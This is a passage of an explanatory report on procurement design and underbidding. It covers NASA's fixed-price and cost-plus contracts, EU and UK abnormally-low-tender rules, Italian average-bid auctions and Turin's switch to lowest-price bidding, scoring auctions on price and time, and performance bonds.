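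The contracts still protected NASA from most of the cost of delay. By 2019 the schedule had slipped by nearly three years, but the total cost of the two contracts had risen by no more than 5 percent. Boeing bore much of the remaining cost through its losses on Starliner. Fixed payments discouraged both companies from changing designs or running expensive extra tests, and NASA had to add money to both contracts when it wanted more parachute tests.

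In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight meant to last about ten days. Its propulsion system failed in several places, and the astronauts stayed for more than nine months before returning on Crew Dragon. NASA (2026) gave the flight its most serious mishap classification.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of its June 2026 audit, concludes that NASA trusted Boeing too much because of the company's long experience and accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator data. The auditors questioned another $127.9 million that NASA had paid for flights that may never take place.

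NASA's desire for a second supplier may have weakened its judgment. According to The Space Review, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. These managers had come to resemble sponsors of weapons programs, who lose if an honest assessment stops the project.

Boeing now plans to launch Starliner without a crew in January 2027 and with one in 2028, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). Regular crew flights would then begin about 11 years late and two or three years before NASA plans to retire the station.

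### The Space Launch System and Orion

NASA used cost-plus contracts for the Space Launch System (SLS), a giant rocket for missions to the Moon, and for Orion, the capsule it carries. In 2011, NASA hired the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton to review its cost estimates for the two projects. *Auditors to NASA* (Clark, 2011) reported that the reviewers found NASA's assumptions too optimistic. They considered the estimates reasonable for planning the next three to five years but the financial reserves "insufficient", according to *Independent Study Casts Financial Doubt on NASA SLS Program* (Satellite News, 2011).

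Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. The inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to build and launch, not counting development. Costs also grew on equipment for later missions. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Reports* records a $383 million contract in 2019 for a second mobile launch tower. By 2024 the inspector general expected the tower to cost as much as $2.7 billion. The auditors also reported rising costs and delays on a more powerful version of the rocket and criticized Boeing's quality management and inexperienced workforce.

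NASA has since terminated or repurposed the tower and the rocket's new upper stage as part of a wider change to its lunar plans. So a buyer can stop a cost-plus project too, but it has to pay for the work done so far, even if that work produced nothing useful. With milestone payments, it pays only for the stages the company completed.

SLS has a poor record, but comparing it with Falcon 9 cannot show what milestone payments would have saved, because SLS and Orion have to send people to the Moon, while Falcon 9 first carried cargo to a station in low orbit. Boeing is a more informative case because it worked on SLS under a cost-plus contract and on Starliner for fixed milestone payments. It was years late on both, which suggests that fixed payments did more to determine who paid for the delays than to prevent them.

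### Spacesuits and lunar landers

NASA has had mixed results since extending the approach to other equipment. In 2022 it hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to compete to supply new spacesuits. In 2024 NASA and Collins agreed to remove the company's orders, which left Axiom without its original rival.

Small lunar cargo landers have been even less reliable. NASA pays companies fixed prices to deliver its instruments to the Moon. Two of the companies it chose early on never flew. OrbitBeyond gave up its order in 2019, and Masten went bankrupt in 2022. On the first four flights, in 2024 and 2025, Astrobotic's lander leaked propellant and never reached the surface, both of Intuitive Machines' landers tipped over, and Firefly's landed safely. NASA can tolerate such failures on flights that carry only instruments, but it couldn't if they carried astronauts.

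NASA's contracts for crewed landers are a closer comparison with SLS, since both are for difficult lunar missions. The inspector general found in 2026 that NASA had controlled the costs of its contracts with SpaceX and Blue Origin. According to New Space Economy, NASA had committed nearly $7 billion since 2019 and expected the total to exceed $18 billion by 2030. But SpaceX's lander will not be ready for a June 2027 landing. A company paid a fixed sum also has little reason to test more than its milestones require, and the auditors worried that neither company has to include full life support or practice the crew's return from the surface on its uncrewed test flight.

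Both companies also have extremely wealthy founders and hope to sell their rockets to other customers, so they can spend more than NASA pays them. A company whose only possible customer is the government would find this much harder, as Rocketplane Kistler did.

### Why the second supplier mattered most

The crew program provides the best evidence that funding more than one company is the most important part of the model. Boeing and SpaceX both had fixed payments, but only SpaceX produced a capsule that NASA could use. If NASA had chosen Boeing alone, it would still depend on Russia to carry its astronauts. Funding a second company cost billions of dollars, but NASA could not have known in 2014 which of the two it would need.

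The right to stop paying a failing company makes it cheaper for NASA to fund a second supplier. Suppose each company has a 60 percent chance of success and would receive 100 for finishing. Funding two companies instead of one raises NASA's chance of getting a spacecraft from 60 to 84 percent, if their results are independent. If NASA has to pay failed companies in full, the two cost 200. If it can stop a failing company after paying 15, as it did with Rocketplane Kistler, the average cost of funding two falls to 132.

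The saving is smaller when a company fails late. Starliner's most serious problems appeared on a test flight almost ten years after NASA awarded the contract. The companies' results may also be linked. Both cargo spacecraft now serving the station launch on Falcon 9, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, so a fault in that rocket could ground them both.

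Only a handful of companies have worked under the model, and SpaceX accounts for much of its success. The evidence for keeping a second supplier is therefore strong in the crew program but limited beyond it. NASA does not have enough flights under contract to staff the space station through 2030 and will have to buy more from Boeing or SpaceX. Until NASA certifies Starliner, SpaceX will have no American rival for those orders.

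## Rules for rejecting abnormally low tenders

Few buyers can pay for a backup supplier, so most have to decide before signing whether a very low price is safe to accept. European buyers call a bid an "abnormally low tender" when it is so low that they doubt the work can be done for that price. The law lets them reject such a bid after hearing the bidder's explanation.

When a buyer notices that a price is far below the other bids, its own estimate or what it paid for similar work, it asks the bidder to explain, because an efficient firm and a reckless one can submit the same price. The buyer may reject the bid if the explanation is unsatisfactory. An excerpt from Sanchez-Graells lists what an explanation could cover under Britain's 2015 regulations, including the chosen technical solution, exceptionally favorable conditions, an original design and compliance with labor and environmental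 law.

### European and British law

Article 69 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires buyers to ask for an explanation whenever a tender appears abnormally low. The directive does not define how low that is. According to Local Government Lawyer, in a case brought by the company Veridos, the EU's Court of Justice left the method for identifying such tenders to member states and their buyers. But the court held that a buyer that suspects a tender is abnormally low must identify it.

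Section 19 of Britain's *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since February 24, 2025, gives buyers more freedom. A buyer "may disregard" a tender whose price it considers abnormally low. The buyer must first notify the bidder and give it a reasonable opportunity to show that it can perform the contract for that price. If the bidder does so to the buyer's satisfaction, the buyer may not reject the tender because of its low price.

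A British buyer has to ask the bidder about a suspiciously low price only if it wants to reject the bid. Section 19 does not stop it from accepting the bid without asking, whereas an EU buyer with the same doubts has to ask before it can accept.

The British test also does little about buy-ins. Boeing, for example, knowingly bid below cost on the MQ-25 drone, but it could afford the loss. Under section 19, a firm in that position could correctly argue that it was able to perform the contract for the price offered. The test protects the buyer from a contractor that runs out of money, but not from one that plans to recover its loss later.

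The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) lists the rules on abnormally low tenders among the provisions that buyers often struggle to interpret. Buyers also have fewer other prices to compare with a suspicious one, often only two or three, because the average number of bids fell from 5.4 in 2006–2010 to 3.4 in 2017–2024. The European Parliament has asked the Commission for a clear and harmonized method, mainly out of concern about subsidized firms from outside the EU.

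### What the 2026 proposal would change

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (2026), or Public Procurement Act, on September 9. It would replace the 2014 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. An earlier draft, which leaked with the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, shows how the Commission was considering changing the rules on low tenders.

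Article 96 of the leaked draft would require buyers to demand an explanation for any price "significantly below" the other tenders, the buyer's own estimate or the value of comparable past contracts. The draft does not specify how far below is significant. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. For example, the winning bid for the Panama Canal locks was 25 percent below the next bid but only 10 percent below the buyer's estimate.

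The explanation would have to show that the price was economically viable over the lifetime of the contract. This is a harder test for a firm that is buying in, because being able to afford a loss does not make the price viable. If the evidence did not account for the low price, the buyer would have to exclude the bidder, whereas today it can generally choose whether to. The buyer would also have to record its reasons for accepting any explanation, though an official who wanted a low figure to protect a project's budget could still accept a weak one.

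The draft also reverses the burden of proof for some subsidized firms. If the EU's foreign subsidy rules had barred a firm from a contract in the same field within the previous three years, the buyer would presume that its tender was abnormally low unless the firm proved otherwise.

These provisions may have changed before September, because other parts of the text did. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the leak, noted that the draft had no size threshold below which contract changes were automatically allowed. The adopted proposal allows changes of up to 15 percent of the initial contract value without a new competition, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. Current law has a similar allowance of 15 percent for construction and 10 percent for goods and services. A contractor that bid 10 percent too low could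 recover the shortfall within the proposed allowance if it persuaded the buyer that the changes were needed.

The proposal has attracted more attention for setting a minimum weight for quality, which would make price less decisive. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it, and it would apply only two years after it entered into force.

### Letting a formula reject the lowest bid

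Asking bidders to explain their low prices takes time and skilled staff, so some buyers have used a formula instead. The simplest formula rejects every bid that is more than a set distance below the average. Other formulas award the contract to the bid closest to the average.

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for a job and receives bids of 67 from firm A, 76 from B, 80 from C, 88 from D and 94 from E. The average is 81.

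| Rule | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | A | 67 |
| Lowest price, after rejecting bids more than 10 percent below the average | B | 76 |
| Closest to the average | C | 80 |

Italy used a more complicated version for most public works below about €5 million, which Decarolis (2013) describes in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*. Italian firms bid a discount from the maximum price, so the five bids here become discounts of 33, 24, 20, 12 and 6 percent. The formula set aside the top and bottom tenth of the bids and averaged the rest. If that meant one bid at each end, the average of the remaining three would be 18.7. The formula then averaged the remaining discounts above 18.7 (24 and 20) to get 22. The largest discount below 22 won, so the contract would go to C at a price of 80. The formula applied only when at least five firms bid.

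Italy adopted this rule in 1998, after unreliable contractors had repeatedly won with very low bids. It had first tried requiring larger security deposits from firms offering unusually large discounts. Civil engineers had proposed average-bid auctions for the same reason earlier in the 1990s. Versions later spread to Colombia and parts of Japan and China.

### Why firms bid alike

Under an average-bid rule, a firm wins by guessing what the others will bid, and its own costs hardly matter. If everyone else bids 100, a firm that offers 90 is farthest from the average and loses. Decarolis showed that Italy's version has only one equilibrium, in which every firm bids the maximum price and a lottery effectively decides the winner.

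Real bids were not that high, because firms could look up past winning discounts and aim for the same range. In the city of Turin, the winning discount was typically around 18 percent, and nearly all the bids in each auction were close to it. This clustering shows that the firms expected one another to bid about 18 percent, but it is little evidence of what the work cost.

Firms can do better by coordinating their bids. In the example, D loses with a bid of 88. If D arranges for one friendly firm to bid 100, the average rises from 81 to 84.2, which is closer to D's bid than to C's. D wins, and the buyer pays 88 instead of 80. Italy's formula is harder to manipulate because it drops the most extreme bids, but with three friendly bids of 100, D would win under that formula too. Coordinated bids can also manipulate a rule that only rejects low bids. Two bids of 100 would raise the cutoff from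 72.9 to 77.8, which would eliminate B as well as A.

This kind of collusion occurred in and around Turin, where prosecutors accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels to rig average-bid auctions. In a study of these auctions that Decarolis summarizes, Conley and Decarolis found that bidding the way these firms did can be an equilibrium even when some competitors are independent. The outcome is still close to a lottery, but the cartels are more likely to win. The price is usually below the maximum but higher than in a lowest-price auction.

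A lottery also gives work to inefficient firms. If five firms could do a job for 62, 68, 74, 80 and 86, a randomly chosen winner's cost would average 74, which is 19 percent more than the cheapest firm's.

The rule does have some advantages. A random winner is no more likely than any other bidder to be desperate or careless, and its price usually leaves a comfortable margin for bad luck. The buyer also doesn't need engineers to examine the bids.

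### What happened when Turin switched to the lowest price

In January 2003, after the collusion became public, the city of Turin replaced average-bid auctions with lowest-price auctions. The surrounding county did the same two months later. The national government challenged both reforms in court, which stopped other local governments from following until the law changed in 2006. Decarolis could therefore compare Turin and its county with similar buyers that might have switched but had to keep the old rule. The study covers simple public works, mostly road jobs, with maximum prices between €300,000 and €5 million.

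The table shows the averages before and after the switch. The discount and the cost overrun are both percentages of the maximum price.

| | City of Turin | County of Turin | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | 17.1 to 31.0 | 17.3 to 27.7 | 12.8 to 12.4 |
| Cost overrun | 5.8 to 13.9 | 6.9 to 6.7 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Delay, as a percentage of contract time | 47 to 56 | 63 to 80 | 63 to 54 |
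| Days from opening bids to award | 147 to 121 | 98 to 102 | 59 to 31 |
| Number of bidders | 60 to 8 | 40 to 13 | 38 to 47 |

The number of bidders fell sharply. Most of the 60 firms that used to bid for the city's jobs apparently had no interest in competing on price, as one would expect if their earlier bids had been like lottery tickets.

Comparing the city with similar buyers, Decarolis estimates that the switch raised its winning discount by about 13 percent of the maximum price and its cost overruns by about 6 percent. On those figures, the city lost 46 percent of its initial savings in renegotiation after award. Decarolis gives the share as "at least half" in the abstract and as between a third and a half in the body, but either way the city still paid less than before.

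The county's discount rose by only about 8 percent, so its initial savings were more than a third smaller than the city's. But its overruns rose by about a third as much as the city's, and the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Decarolis attributes the difference to screening. Both buyers could reject a low bid they found unreliable, but the county seems to have checked more carefully. Relative to similar buyers, the switch added 35 to 59 days to the county's time to choose a winner and 24 to 34 days to the city's.

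By these estimates, the city and the county ended up with similar savings. The city saved 13 but lost 6 of that, while the county saved 8 and lost at most 2. Screening therefore made the county's final prices more predictable but not clearly lower.

The evidence that screening caused even this difference is suggestive at best. The county had a smaller budget than the city and relied more on money from the state, so it had less room to pay for overruns whether or not it screened bids. The effect on winning prices held up in further tests, but the effects on overruns and delays lost statistical significance when Decarolis allowed for separate trends over time. The figures for delays are especially hard to interpret because the county's average delay grew more than the city's in the raw data, but less after Decarolis adjusted for the comparison buyers and the type of work.

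Decarolis cites a study by Cameron of 93 long-term power contracts in five American states during the 1980s. The study found that lowest-price auctions raised the probability of a breach by 50 percent compared with negotiation.

### Italy's retreat and the mixed rules

From July 2006, Italian buyers could choose between average-bid and lowest-price auctions. By October 2008, 26 of the buyers in Decarolis's second sample had switched to lowest-price auctions and 157 had not. Those that switched tended to be larger and to run more auctions. The government banned average-bid auctions above €1 million in November 2008, but allowed them again in May 2011 after complaints. Small buyers said they could not afford to screen bids properly, and Milan feared delays to its preparations for the 2015 World Expo.

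The average winning discount rose from 16 to 36 percent for buyers that the ban forced to switch, and from 16 to 33 percent for the volunteers. But the time the forced buyers took to choose a winner appears to have grown about twice as much as it did for the volunteers. The second sample has no data on how the jobs turned out, so it cannot show whether the extra checking was worth it.

Italy has since combined the two kinds of auction. The lowest bid wins if few firms take part, and an average-bid rule applies if many do. When they bid, firms do not know which rule will apply. Stähler and Tulli modeled this system in *The Costs and Benefits of Mediocrity* (2026) and found that relying more on the average makes firms more likely to finish the work but raises their bids.

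Suppose a job will probably cost a firm 90 but has a one-in-five chance of costing 100. If strong competition pushes the price down to 94, the firm would lose 6 by finishing a job that costs 100, and it may walk away. At a price of 101, it would finish either way. The buyer would pay 7 more on every job to avoid abandonment on one in five, so the higher price is worth paying only if abandonment would cost the buyer more than 35.

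In Stähler and Tulli's simulation of the Italian market, more firms were willing to finish the work at a loss-making cost under the mixed rule, but the small improvement in actual completion did not make up for the higher prices. This result depends on the costs they assumed, and a buyer for whom an unfinished job would be disastrous could reasonably still choose the mixed rule.

### Telling an efficient bidder from a reckless one

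A formula cannot do this, because it uses only the price. In the five-bid example, A's 67 is 17.5 below the average of the other four bids. If A owns an asphalt plant beside the site that saves it 9 and has an idle crew that saves another 5, those savings explain most of the gap. The buyer can visit the plant and check the crew's other commitments. If A has simply assumed that its workers will need a fifth fewer hours than the other bidders' workers, the buyer should ask what they will do differently and whether they have done it before.

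An honest mistake is the easiest problem to find this way, since a firm that has left something out usually wants to know. A bidder suffering from the winner's curse may defend its estimate sincerely, so the buyer has to test the assumptions rather than judge the firm's confidence. A firm that is buying in will probably have prepared a good answer. The buyer can learn most by asking it whether the price covers the expected cost and, if not, where the rest of the money will come from.

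Checking a low bid costs little compared with the value of the contract. Decarolis estimates the cost at about €19,000 for two engineers working 58 days, excluding legal costs if a rejected bidder sues. Switching to lowest-price auctions saved €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. Buyers rejected the lowest bid in about 10 percent of these auctions, so if every check cost €19,000, they would spend about €190,000 for each bid they rejected. That would be hard to justify on jobs worth around €1 million unless the prospect of a check also discouraged reckless firms from bidding low.

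However, discouraging low bids can make contracts more expensive. Firms that expect to have to defend a large discount may offer a smaller one, even if they could do the work for less. The county's discount rose by about 5 percentage points less than the city's, a difference of roughly €50,000 on an average contract. If screening caused most of that difference, the county lost more money to weaker competition than it spent on the engineers.

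The checks also take longer when the law gives bidders a fair hearing. Italy's 2006 rules gave a firm at least 15 days to justify its price in writing, at least five more to answer the buyer's objections and at least three days' notice of an oral hearing. A large buyer can keep engineers and lawyers on staff to do the checks, but a small town that awards a few contracts a year cannot. Decarolis therefore recommends that a county or regional office screen bids for many small buyers.

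## Scoring bids on quality, schedule and risk as well as price

Investigating a suspicious price takes engineers and lawyers that many buyers don't have. A buyer can instead make a low price less decisive by counting other things too. In a scoring auction, each bidder promises a price and other attributes, such as a completion date, and the best combined score wins. The simplest scoring rule is:

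score = value of promised quality − price

Suppose two firms bid to repair a road, and each day of work costs road users 10,000 in lost time. The buyer adds the cost of the days each firm proposes to that firm's price, and the bid with the lower total wins.

| Bidder | Price | Days | Cost to road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 million | 200 | 2.0 million | 12.0 million |
| B | 10.4 million | 150 | 1.5 million | 11.9 million |

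B wins although its price is 400,000 higher. The buyer pays an extra 8,000 for each of the 50 days B saves, so A would win if the buyer valued a day at less than 8,000.

### How the scoring rule shapes what firms offer

The economist Yeon-Koo Che analyzed such rules in 1993. According to *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, by Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, Che proved that a rational firm's choice of quality does not depend on how hard it competes on price. B should save ten more days if that costs 70,000, because its total falls by 100,000, but not if it costs 130,000. Stronger competition would lower B's price but not change its number of days. Firms therefore offer the efficient speed when the rule values a day at its true worth.

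Che also showed that a buyer who wants the best deal for itself should give quality less weight in the score than the buyer actually places on it. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 10 to the buyer. Providing q units costs an efficient firm q²/2 and its only rival q². To win, the efficient firm must match the best score its rival could offer, but it keeps any profit left after doing so.

| Weight per unit of quality | Quality offered | Price | Winner's profit | Buyer's true gain |
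|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 48 | 16 | 32 |

The lower weight on quality shrinks the efficient firm's advantage, so the buyer gives up some quality but saves more than that quality is worth on the price. If both firms were equally efficient, competition would already have removed the profit, and the lower weight would cut the buyer's gain from 50 to 48. A government that cares about the total benefit, including the contractor's profit, has no reason to reduce the weight.

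Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, showed that scoring does better than setting a minimum standard and taking the lowest bid that meets it. In their model, the firm that can do the basic job most cheaply is not always the one that can improve on it most cheaply. Suppose A could not finish the road in 150 days for less than 11.0 million. If the buyer required 150 days, B could charge almost 11.0 million and still win. Under the scoring rule, B has to bid below 10.5 million to beat A's slower offer.

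Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring auctions also do better than bargaining and often come close to the best possible procedure. Their model assumes that quality is contractible, meaning the buyer can write the promised quality into the contract and enforce it.

### Price and time on California's highways

Ordinary highway contracts give builders little reason to hurry. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, cite US 101 in Silicon Valley, which carried more than 175,000 commuters a day. A half-hour delay in each direction would cost them $1.75 million a day if their time were worth $10 an hour. California's standard contracts had generous deadlines and charged builders at most $40,000 for each day they were late.

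On some larger jobs, the state asked bidders for a price and a number of days and scored the two together. Bajari and Lewis collected data on more than 1,300 contracts awarded from 2003 to 2008. Their main comparison is between 79 price-and-time contracts and 603 standard ones in five districts. Winners of the price-and-time contracts promised to finish in an average of 59.5 percent of the time the state's engineers had estimated, and they nearly always met their dates. Lewis and Bajari (2011) report in the published version, *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, that scoring time as well as price made completion 30 to 40 percent faster.

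The researchers estimated that road users gained about $6.5 million per contract. They assumed that construction slowed traffic from 55 to 35 miles per hour over no more than five miles, and valued time at $12 an hour for a car and $28 an hour for a truck. The winning bids were about $1.5 million higher than on similar standard contracts, with estimates from $1.2 million to $2.1 million depending on the method. The average price-and-time contract was worth $23 million.

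Even half the gain would exceed the added cost. But the state had chosen jobs where delays were especially expensive, so the gain from scoring would be smaller on a typical road. The state pays the higher price from its budget, while road users receive the benefit. An official under pressure to save money might therefore avoid a rule that is good for the public.

A contractor can save a few days cheaply by cutting the spare time from its schedule, but saving many days requires extra crews and longer shifts. The researchers estimate that the cost of the last day saved rises with roughly the cube of the number of days saved, so saving half as many days would cost about one-sixteenth as much in total. Their model suggests that California should use price-and-time bidding on more contracts but reward speed less on each. This would raise the gain to road users, net of contractors' costs, from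 $359 million to about $1.2 billion without increasing the total cost of speeding up the work.

These results are strong evidence that scoring can speed up work. They don't show whether it leads contractors to price their bids more honestly, because the comparison of outcomes after award covers days and penalties but not cost growth. A contractor could promise a realistic date and still bid too low on price.

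### How daily penalties make a time bid binding

A bidder can understate its completion time as easily as its costs. In some of California's first contracts awarded on price and time, the penalty for each late day was lower than the amount each day added to a bid's score, and contractors bid a completion time of just one day.

Suppose B plans to take 150 days but promises to finish in one. If the score values each day at 10,000, the false promise improves B's total by 1.49 million. If the penalty is only 4,000 a day, B expects to pay 596,000 for finishing 149 days late. It can add that amount to its price and still improve its total by 894,000. If the penalty were 10,000 a day, B would add 1.49 million to its price and gain nothing from the false promise.

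California therefore began to set the two amounts equal. The average daily penalty was about $12,000 on price-and-time contracts and $7,000 on comparable standard ones. Under Caltrans' *Project Delivery Directive*, managers who depart from its usual criteria also cannot value a day at less than the standard late penalty. The state can ask a winning bidder with an unrealistic completion date for a convincing timetable, but it generally avoids disqualifying bidders for fear of lawsuits.

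The penalty works only if the state's engineer on site counts the days fairly. The engineer excludes days lost to bad weather or other problems outside the contractor's control, so a contractor in a hurry might press for more exclusions. It might also do poor work. Bajari and Lewis found no significant increase in excluded days or in deductions for breaking the contract's terms. Contractors therefore do not seem to have met their dates in these ways, or at least inspectors did not notice it.

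Penalties also increase the contractor's risk. Lewis and Bajari (2014) studied highway contracts in Minnesota and found that contractors adjusted their effort when unexpected problems affected their progress. A higher penalty makes a contractor work harder to catch up, but it also makes the contractor lose more money when it has bad luck. Contractors that dislike risk will charge for it in their bids, as the Massachusetts bridge builders did for uncertain quantities.

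The same approach can work for any promise that the buyer can measure, such as the smoothness of a road surface or the fuel an aircraft burns. It works less well if the buyer cannot collect the penalty or the contractor can renegotiate the promise, as some Indian power companies did after winning with bids that set low prices for distant years. Other promises are too vague to enforce. A bidder may win points for an "experienced team" and then send its best engineers to another job, unless the contract names them and sets a charge for replacing them.

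### Why a promise of low risk is harder to enforce

A buyer cannot observe a bidder's probability of failure the way it can count late days. Suppose a failure would cost the buyer 10 million, and the buyer adds its expected loss from each bidder to that bidder's price. A bidder that privately thinks it has a 20 percent chance of failing should have 2 million added. If it claims 5 percent, the buyer adds only 0.5 million, so the false claim helps the bid as much as a price cut of 1.5 million.

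The project will probably succeed anyway, and then nobody will have reason to question the claim. If it fails, the bidder can say that this was the one time in 20. Even ten similar contracts might not show whether the claim was accurate. A firm with a true risk of 20 percent per contract would fail no more than once in ten 38 percent of the time, and a firm with a true risk of 5 percent would fail at least twice about 9 percent of the time.

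In theory, the buyer could copy the daily penalty by charging the contractor the actual loss minus the loss it predicted. A bidder that claimed a 5 percent risk of failure would pay 9.5 million after a failure and receive 0.5 million after a success. If the true risk were 20 percent, it would pay 1.5 million on average, the same amount it gained in the score. But many contractors could not afford 9.5 million, and the two sides would argue about who had caused the failure. A written assessment that calls the risk "moderate" is even harder to enforce because it contains no number to compare with the results.

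American defense buyers avoid part of this problem by rating the risk themselves. Under the Pentagon's 2022 source selection procedures, officials rate a proposal's technical risk as low, moderate, high or unacceptable, based on how likely its weaknesses are to cause delays, higher costs or poor performance. They then usually use judgment to weigh the rating against price, without assigning risk a fixed dollar value.

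Bidders can still influence the rating because officials get much of their information from the proposals. A firm that describes a difficult problem honestly may get a worse rating than one that leaves it out. Officials can also count the same weakness as either a risk or a cost. On the B-21, the Air Force treated Northrop's low-skilled workforce as a cost rather than a technical risk.

Little published research compares these ratings with the programs' later costs, so it is hard to know how often they are right. They can be very wrong, as with the KC-46 tanker, which was supposed to be a low-risk program.

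### Europe's minimum weight for quality

The EU's proposed Public Procurement Act would make scoring on price and quality the standard way to award public contracts. Quality would have to count for at least 30 percent, or 50 percent in labor-intensive contracts, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*. A buyer could depart from this if it explained how it would ensure quality another way. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* says buyers could still choose on price alone if the specifications or contract conditions were enough to secure quality.

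Many buyers already score quality. Camboni (2023) reports that 57 percent of EU public contracts above €150,000 used both price and quality in 2021. ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a press release from an environmental coalition, says more than 60 percent of public contracts go to the cheapest offer. The figures may cover different contracts, but both could be true of the same ones, since the cheapest bid can win on a combined score. Clifford Chance expected the minimum weight to affect mainly small contracts, because large ones usually include quality criteria already. The rule would therefore have the least effect on large contracts, where a misleadingly low bid can do the most damage.

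Giving quality a 30 percent weight would make underbidding less effective but would not remove the incentive to do it. Suppose a buyer gives the lowest price 70 points and every other price proportionally fewer. Two firms expect the work to cost 100. The first bids 100 and earns 25 of the 30 quality points, while the second earns 20. If the second also bids 100, it loses 95 to 90. If it bids 92, it wins 90 to 89.4. With a 50 percent weight for quality and the same relative ratings, it would have to bid about 83. A firm that expects to recover the difference through change orders might accept either loss.

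The second firm could also win without cutting its price if it gained six more quality points by promising something it did not expect to deliver. Giving quality more weight therefore makes it more important to enforce what bidders promise.

In the Panama Canal competition, technical merit counted for more than price, but Sacyr's very low bid still won because it ranked first on both. A quality score can keep a low bid from winning only if the evaluators notice the bid's flaws.

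Albano and colleagues provide some evidence that the weight given to quality matters. They had Italian students compete in groups of five for an imaginary contract. When quality counted for one-third of the score, close to the proposed minimum, the bidder able to offer the best combination of price and quality won 43 percent of the auctions. When quality counted for two-thirds, that bidder won 95 percent. The students also bid more aggressively on price when price had the higher weight. But the quality each student offered was fixed and known to the buyer, and nobody could bid below cost, so the experiment did not test inflated promises or buy-ins.

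Much of the quality score may also be unrelated to whether the price is realistic. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office complains in *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) that environmental and social benefits, innovation and staff qualifications would all compete for the same share. The Next Web points out in *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* that being a European supplier could also count as quality. A buyer could meet the minimum without giving any points for a credible schedule or cost estimate.

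The European Commission's leaked draft required all award criteria to be measurable and allowed buyers to score a delivery date. It also let them adjust payments according to results, but did not require them to. A European buyer could therefore have copied California by scoring the completion date and charging the same amount for each late day, but it could also have awarded points for a date and charged nothing when the contractor missed it. According to Clifford Chance, the draft also dropped a limit that generally keeps later contract changes below 50 percent of the original value. The adopted proposal may differ on these points, and the law firm Jones Day does not expect it to become law before late 2027.

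## Bonds and past-performance records

A penalty for finishing late or breaking other promises works only if the contractor can pay it. A firm close to bankruptcy has little to lose, so it can bid less than a healthy rival with the same costs. Buyers can protect themselves by requiring a bond, in which another company guarantees the work, or by considering firms' past performance when awarding contracts.

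### Why a firm near bankruptcy can bid lowest

Suppose a job is equally likely to cost 80 or 140. A healthy firm would have to finish the job whatever it cost. A weak firm has only 10 left, so if the job costs 140, it will close down and lose only the 10.

| Firm and bid | Result if the job costs 80 | Result if the job costs 140 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy firm bids 100 | +20 | −40 | −10 |
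| Weak firm bids 100 | +20 | −10 | +5 |
| Healthy firm bids 110 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Weak firm bids 90 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The healthy firm has to bid 110 to break even, but the weak firm can bid as low as 90. The weak firm has not misjudged the cost, and it does not need change orders to recover a loss.

The buyer saves nothing by accepting the bid of 90. If the job costs 140, the buyer has to finish it and can recover only 10 from the firm, so the buyer pays 130. The buyer's average cost is therefore 110, the same as the healthy firm's bid, plus the expense of delays, lawsuits and finding another contractor. The buyer does even worse if there is only one weak bidder, because that firm can bid 109 and still win. The average cost is then 119.5, not counting the expense of disruption.

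Waehrer (1995) modeled this problem using auctions in which any winner could cancel by paying the same fixed damages. Zheng (2001) let bidders' budgets differ and found that the poorest may bid most aggressively. Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, applied the idea to firms competing for construction work. In their model, all firms have the same costs, so if any bidder is at risk of bankruptcy, the one with the least money wins.

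More bidders can make this worse. If one firm in ten is in trouble, the chance that at least one bidder is in trouble rises from 27 percent with three bidders to 65 percent with ten. But firms also differ in their costs, so a larger field may include a more efficient firm.

Zheng's work was inspired by a 1996 auction in which the US government sold radio frequencies for around $10 billion and let the winners pay later. Many of the winners went bankrupt. According to Calveras and colleagues, most of the defaulters' licenses were still tied up in court seven years later.

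### How a performance bond changes the bids

A performance bond is a third party's guarantee to pay the buyer if the contractor fails to complete the work. In the United States, specialized companies called sureties issue these bonds. Sureties must hold enough capital to pay claims, and the Treasury keeps a list of those that qualify.

In the example, a bond of 40 removes the weak firm's advantage. Suppose the surety examines the firm's finances and charges it 20 for the guarantee. If the firm bids 110 and the job costs 80, it earns 10 after paying the fee. If the job costs 140, the firm has only 100 to spend, which is the price of 110 plus its own 10, minus the fee. The surety pays the remaining 40, and the firm loses its 10.

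The weak firm now breaks even at 110, just like its healthy rival. The surety also breaks even, because it always collects 20 and pays out 40 half the time. It would not charge the healthy firm for this risk, because that firm can cover its own losses. A smaller bond of 20 would help less, because the weak firm could still bid as low as 100.

This works only if the surety can tell the two firms apart. Before issuing a bond, it typically asks for audited accounts, a business plan, the names of key staff, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation. It then charges a percentage of the bond's value, and the most financially secure contractors pay the lowest rate. If a contractor defaults, the surety can finish the job itself, find a replacement contractor or pay the buyer's costs of finishing it, up to the value of the bond.

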